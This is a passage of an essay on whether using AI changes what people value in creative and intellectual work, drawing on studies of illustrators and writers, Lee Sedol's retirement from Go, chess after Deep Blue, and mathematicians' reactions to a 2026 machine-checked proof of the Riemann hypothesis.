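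Illustrators reached a quality score of 53 in 15 minutes with AI, compared with an hour without it. After that, the pictures improved slowly, and by 60 minutes further work made no detectable difference. Many illustrators stopped at about that point. Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Of the illustrators who used it, 36% produced a worse picture than they had without it, and most of them had spent less time on the worse picture.

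Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, but their own analysis suggests that the illustrators wanted the same things as before. They were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had improved the picture less, and this relation was about equally strong with and without AI. The AI changed how much another 15 minutes improved the picture, but not how much improvement the illustrators required to keep working.

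This resembles a mild version of blocking the result. Once further work stops improving the picture, someone who cares only about the picture has no reason to continue, while someone who loves the work does. On that reading, the illustrators who stopped after an hour look like sightseers and those who continued to the time limit look like strivers. But some of those who continued may have hoped one more improvement would win them a prize. Those who stopped may love drawing but not adjusting details of a picture drawn by AI, in which case the AI had already replaced the pursuit they valued.

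About a fifth of the illustrators who could use the AI chose not to. Some may have wanted to draw the picture themselves, even with money at stake, but others may have distrusted the software, as did some of the people who wouldn't let an AI bargain for them.

### What people choose to give to AI

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) examines motivation for the assisted work itself, which Wu's main result doesn't cover. In the first study, 201 Americans recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated their reasons for making each. Intrinsic reasons, such as growing and learning or expressing one's true self, averaged 4.93 out of 7 for the work made alone and 4.08 for the work made with AI. In a second study, with 250 people in Britain, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21. Ratings of reasons such as money and fame differed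 much less between the two works in the American study, and did not differ reliably in the British one.

People also said the works made with AI contained less of their love (3.92 against 5.60 in the British study), and they felt more guilt about these works, though not much.

Carson and colleagues take this as evidence that AI weakens the connection between creators and their work. But participants chose which projects to do with AI, and they may have chosen the ones they cared about less. A man might write a poem for his sister's wedding alone and use AI to write a verse for an office birthday card. He would report more love and more intrinsic motivation for the wedding poem, even if using AI had not changed how he felt. Carson and colleagues checked that people described similar types of work with and without AI, and in the American study each group included 59 pieces of writing. That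 doesn't rule out this explanation, because both of the man's poems would count as writing.

If that is what happened, the results are weaker evidence of harm but more useful for telling people apart. People would already be keeping the work they value doing for themselves, and an observer could learn something from which projects they hand over. To test this, researchers could ask people to list several projects they were about to start and rate how much they wanted to do each one themselves, then randomly choose which ones they did with AI.

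### Sorting people by what they enjoyed before

An average effect can hide opposite effects on two kinds of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises enjoyment by 1 point for people who dislike writing and lowers it by 2 for people who love it. In a compulsory course where eight students in ten dislike writing and the rest love it, average enjoyment rises by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. In a writers' group where eight in ten love it and the rest dislike it, the average falls by 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 points. Studies of the two groups would reach opposite conclusions even though AI affects each kind of person the same way in both. Differences like this in who took part could explain some of the conflict between the classroom studies and the others.

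A few researchers have divided their results in ways that come close to separating people who value outcomes from people who value pursuing them. Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, found that doing a task with AI reduced meaning and ownership among 408 people, but less among those with high job satisfaction. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people who love their work have the most to lose. But people may be satisfied with their jobs because of the pay, the hours or their colleagues, and lose nothing they care about when AI writes their reports.

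In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues asked 400 people in Britain to play a journalist and write a short article about either a shortage of teachers or pineapple on pizza. Some wrote the article and let an AI polish it, and others gave the AI keywords and edited its draft. Those who wrote it themselves felt much more ownership, averaging 5.45 out of 7 compared with 3.97 for the others. The gap was about the same for both subjects, although people found the article on teachers more meaningful. Caring about a shortage of teachers is different from caring about writing, and the session typically took 11 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about writers who have spent years on their craft.

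Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, have registered a trial, due to end in 2029, that adds a choice to the usual questionnaire. Participants design a book cover with either another person or ChatGPT, then choose between a similar task and a repetitive one. This is close to the free-choice method, but the researchers also vary the length of the repetitive task to measure how strongly people prefer to go on designing. The trial would show whether people are less keen to continue after designing with AI than after designing with a person. Like the free-choice method, though, it cannot separate love of the work from a wish to see it finished.

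Even a reliable change in motivation would not show whether anyone had lost something of value. A manager who never cared about writing emails may find the task duller after using AI. Motivation scales would record a loss, but letting her keep using AI would solve the problem. The same scales would record a gain for a novelist who enjoys an afternoon approving a machine's chapters, though she may realise a year later that she has stopped writing.

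Hosanagar and Ahn's design could deal with cases like these with a small addition. After the first day, when all the students had written alone, the researchers could adapt the would-be cellist's two questions, asking each student whether they would accept a finished story and whether they would write one that was bound to be bad. They would then randomly assign students to plan the story, share the writing with the AI, or only approve the AI's work. If approving disappointed mainly the students who had turned down the finished story, even when the AI's stories were better than their own, the disappointment would fall on people who valued the writing, and the two questions would have identified them in advance.

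## Go, chess and mathematics after machines overtook people

Many Go players, chess players and mathematicians have devoted their lives to what they do, and machines now do much of it better. In effect, they can now get the result they were pursuing from a machine, such as the strongest move in any position or a proof of a theorem they had hoped to prove. Their responses are evidence of what they had wanted, and they concern work that matters more to people than drafting emails or performance reviews, the tasks in many experiments on AI and motivation. But their income and standing changed at the same time, which could also have affected their responses, so a planned test would give better evidence.

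### Lee Sedol and the wish to be the best

Lee Sedol of South Korea was among the best Go players in the world when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat him four games to one in 2016. He retired three years later, at 36. CNN (2019) reported him as saying that even if he became number one through frantic effort, he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

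Lee wanted to be the best, which is different from wanting the outcome or loving the pursuit. If we leave out who plays, the outcome of professional Go is excellent games, and AlphaGo produced more of them. Someone who cared only about those games would have been delighted, and someone who loved the struggle could have gone on playing other people. But a person can stop being the best without any change in how he plays. Even someone who wants to achieve something needn't mind that somebody else does it better.

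Stronger players had not discouraged Lee before. When he turned professional, the champion Lee Chang-ho was "practically a god of Go" to him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He made beating Lee Chang-ho his goal, and doubts that he ever completely surpassed him. But a young player can hope to catch a human champion, who will decline with age. If Lee's explanation is right, he couldn't accept a gap that no amount of work would close. He also said that if he could go back and learn Go again, he wouldn't turn professional, which leaves open whether he would play for fun.

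Lee Se-dol's explanation for his retirement may be incomplete. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* reports that he had already hinted at retiring in March 2019, after losing to a human, the Chinese player Ke Jie. His livelihood was also at stake. The Korean article *I Too Am Someone Who Lost a Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026) quotes him describing himself in the words of its title.

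Lee gave other reasons in Michelle Kim's 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, which Griffin (2026) reproduces in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. He told Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" isn't art. He used to inspire fans by showing them new ways to play, but now, he said, "My reason for playing Go has vanished." So he seems to have lost both his place at the top and a pursuit he valued, exploring the game. A champion of his generation normally had both, and may never have had to ask which mattered more.

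### Go with an answer key

Professionals who stayed in the game now train with KataGo, a program that recommends moves. Kim's article describes Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, studying it for most of his waking hours before a match. A 2022 study found that 37.5% of his moves matched the program's recommendations, compared with 28.5% for players in general. Players used to show their personalities in the first 50 moves of a game, but now they often play the moves the program recommends.

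Learning the machine's openings looks like accepting an offer of the result, but it is weak evidence of what professionals value, because any who refused would lose to opponents who had learned them. Ke Jie has called the recycled openings "very tiring and painful to watch". Nguyen thought a strategy guide would make his card game richer if everyone at the table read it, but Go players have all learned from the machine and their openings seem poorer for it. The middle of the game still branches too much for anyone to memorise, so players have to think for themselves there.

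Go players may also think better than they used to. According to Scientific American, researchers found that the quality of human moves hardly changed over 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, as did the number of new moves. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the blogger and competitive player TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues that the same data show a minimal effect on how well people play.

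It isn't clear who has gained most from AI. Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol, Ten Years After the AlphaGo Match* (2026) reports that Lee thinks it has widened the gap between players, because the strongest are best at using it. Michelle Kim reports that it has narrowed the gap by helping everyone with their openings, and that it has helped women, who for decades had little chance to train with the strongest men. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, had to abandon much of what her father taught her, but AI also gave her more of the game to pursue, because she can now study those men's mistakes and no longer thinks of them as invincible.

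In July 2026 Shin beat KataGo by two games to one, as Kwon (2026) reports in the Korean article *Shin's Move Beyond AI*. He had a two-stone start, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *The Third Human–Machine Go Match Begins* (2026). A head start doesn't help someone who needs to be the best, but it gives someone who wants a struggle a hard game he can win. So Shin's decision to play fits striving play, though a televised match offers other rewards. Lee also took a two-stone start against a Korean program just after retiring, and said he wanted to "play comfortably". Perhaps he could still enjoy a game once the title was no longer at stake.

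Professional Go survives partly because spectators want to watch people play, even if nobody needs professionals to find the best move. The commentator Park Jeong-sang told Michelle Kim that games between programs are too complex to follow and too flawless to be thrilling.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years programs on ordinary computers could beat any grandmaster. Chess.com, the largest chess website, opened in 2007, so nearly everyone who joined could have known that a machine played better than they ever would. The company announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, and said that more than 10 million of them used the site on a single day in January 2023.

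Many people opened accounts during the pandemic or after watching the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and many accounts are unused. Playing online is also free and requires no travel. We can't tell from the figures how many people would play if machines were still weak, but they are evidence against the idea that people lose interest in an activity once a machine does it better. Most members lost nothing to Deep Blue because they never had any prospect of being the best in the world.

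A large total number of chess players can also hide people who lost something. Someone who wanted to be the strongest player, human or machine, or to find opening moves that nobody had thought of, may have given up chess or never started. Newcomers with other motives would more than replace such people in the total.

Chess players have begun to learn new ideas from the machines that beat them. According to Kim's article, researchers at Google DeepMind extracted new concepts in 2024 from AlphaZero, a program that plays both chess and Go, and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles. In Go, however, even the best players haven't worked out the general principles behind the machines' moves, says Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go. Mathematicians have been in much the same position since November 2026, with answers but not the reasons behind them.

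### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that the distribution of the prime numbers is always close to what is expected. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and no human has read it through. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

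Mathematicians had rarely needed to say what they wanted from a proof. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), written three months before the announcement, lists goals such as solving problems, developing techniques, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could use one or two as stand-ins for the rest. The climbers were in the same position before anyone built the cable car. The November proof separated the goals because it established a truth but, at first, gave people little else.

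Anyone who wanted to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true now has what they wanted. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume it, and Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof confirms them all. But Pagel (2026) calls the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the story in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* Almost nobody had doubted it, and computers had checked the first 12 trillion relevant cases.

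Knowing an answer matters more when people had expected the opposite one or none at all. Another AI-assisted proof from 2026 established that a mathematical object exists, contrary to the claim in an influential 1996 paper that it couldn't. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Engel on that result: "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer". He sounds like someone who wanted the answer and was glad to have AI's help in reaching it.

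Yates describes a different feeling. He had known about the Riemann hypothesis since school, and compares the news of its proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside his bedroom window has vanished. Alpöge felt something similar, although he had helped to prove it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes "a loss of a principal guiding light". Frankfurt's view that a goal is useful before anyone reaches it helps to explain the feeling. It has little to do with machines, since a proof by a human alone would have caused the same loss, except that Yates fears the other landmark problems may soon be solved too.

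### Wanting to know why

The most common complaint is that the proof explains nothing. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. A readable proof also gives a mathematician a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, since she can in principle go through it herself.

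Part of this is a dispute about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede concede that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and several independent programs have checked Alpöge's code. For anyone who wants to rely on the theorem, it is proved. But their complaint still holds if they use a different word, because they are right that people wanted more from a proof than certainty. As the mathematician Kevin Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

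Tao had argued in August that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He divides problem-solving into stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He thinks the last stage is the most valuable. Pagel expects the 17 million lines to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

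Bessis (2026) writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that one of his best theorems was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be a theorem of that sort, then finding definitions that made it simple to state. He thinks mathematicians undervalue this work, and quotes William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding".

Understanding is also an outcome, though these writers may seem to be defending the pursuit against the outcome. A mathematician can learn why the hypothesis is true by reading a book, talking to a colleague or studying a machine's explanation. Each takes some thought to follow, but she doesn't have to discover anything. If all she regrets is not understanding the proof, a good enough explanation will end the regret, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

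McBurnett says machines were producing explanations within days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems to write a 265-page exposition, then produced a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that marks the steps still taken on trust.

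Long documents don't guarantee that anyone understands the proof. Tao complained that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and hurries past the new ones, though he expected it to improve. Go players have studied superhuman moves for years without finding the principles behind them, which also suggests some caution. But KataGo gives them only numbers, whereas people can at least ask a language model for its reasons and follow up with questions.

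Tao also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. An author's apologies and unusually careful passages show a reader where the difficulty lies, and a polished text may remove them. As a young man, he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, writing frustrated notes in the margins, and this taught him how Bourgain thought. If he is right, readers need some struggle to understand. On this argument, the struggle is valuable only as a means to understanding, and a machine could also provide it by leaving some of the work to the reader.

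### Finding it and being first

Someone who wanted to discover the reason herself may have lost less in November than it seemed. She knows there is a proof, but because it is unreadable, she can still look for one that a person could follow. A clear explanation would reveal the reason before she found it.

| What she wanted | Unreadable machine proof | Clear machine explanation | Clear proof by a colleague |
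|---|---|---|---|
| To know that it is true | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| To understand why | Still waiting | Has it | Has it |
| To find the reason herself | Can still look | Must avoid reading it | Must avoid reading it |
| To be first to prove it | Too late | Too late | Too late |

People who want to understand should therefore welcome the machine-written expositions, while people who want to find the reason themselves should regret them, or at least leave them unread. Mathematicians' responses to these expositions will be better evidence of what they value than their disappointment at the original proof was.

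Few of the reactions so far clearly express a wish to find the proof oneself. Bessis comes close when he describes days when the mathematics carried him along like skis on a slope. He is sad that the way of life he knew may disappear, but he left research to found a machine-learning company when AI posed no threat to it. Like the mixed climber who takes the cable car, he may have valued the pursuit and still given it up for something else.

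Tao told an interviewer in October that there was something romantic about the age of heroes such as Andrew Wiles, who worked alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, though a person can admire that life without wanting to live it. Alpöge's letter is mostly about the pleasure of seeing. He led Claude to a promising approach, then watched it move quickly ahead of him, which left him "in awe". He hopes that everyone who loves the mathematics will get to enjoy the same sight. McBurnett reports a similar preference from Jean-Pierre Serre, who said on his 100th birthday that he would rather talk about "the pleasure one finds in watching mathematics move forward" than about the pleasure of discovery. Someone with this preference resembles a spectator at a Go match, who can greatly enjoy watching a machine play.

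Being first is a separate goal. Like Lee's wish to be the best, it depends on what others have done, so a human rival can thwart it as thoroughly as a machine can. Tao wants mathematicians to care less about it. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett also discusses, expect the "ownership culture" of competing for priority to end. They compare theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, and gold is no longer worth fighting over because anyone can make it.

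In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had started working on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. The dispute shows that credit matters to people, but someone can object to unfair treatment without caring much about fame.

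Machines change the situation mainly because they can compete on so many problems. Pagel counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. A mathematician who loses a race to a colleague can enter another one, but if she expects a machine to win that one too, she faces the kind of gap that Lee couldn't accept.

### Who writes, and what they stand to lose

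None of this shows how many mathematicians value outcomes and how many value pursuing them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in formal mathematics, covers many of their public reflections and warns that its selection is not an estimate of what the community thinks. Mathematicians also choose whether to write about the subject. Pagel describes her own post as an existential crisis, and people who aren't having one have less reason to post. A number theorist who only wanted to know the answer may have been pleased by the news and written nothing, and another may be too discouraged to write.

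Some of the writers also have a stake in AI. Alpöge works for the company that built Claude, and Etingof has consulted for it part-time since July, though he says his views are older than that. Tao and Bessis published before the Riemann proof, so they can't have decided that understanding mattered most only because a machine had produced it. But both had already seen AI solve other problems, so their views aren't free of AI's influence.

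Income and status are harder to separate from what people value. De Toffoli and Duede note that aspiring mathematicians are especially worried about whether anyone will need them. A doctoral student may be upset by the proof because they love research or because they expected it to lead to a job, and most students presumably have both reasons to some degree. If fewer people apply for doctorates next year, that won't show that those who didn't apply cared only about results.

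Status can mislead an observer about what someone values, even when machines play no part. Bessis says that he cared more about concepts than theorems, but that he left his most original paper unfinished to complete a more tedious one, which settled a well-known conjecture and permanently raised his standing. Anyone watching him then would have concluded that he cared more about theorems. He explains that the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

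Amateurs and retired people have less to lose, so their choices are easier to interpret. This is one reason the crowds on Chess.com are better evidence about love of the game than a champion's retirement. In mathematics, one could ask retired number theorists whether they want to read the new expositions, and see who still works on the problem. Someone who set aside the 45-page outline and spent the winter looking for her own proof would clearly want more than the answer.
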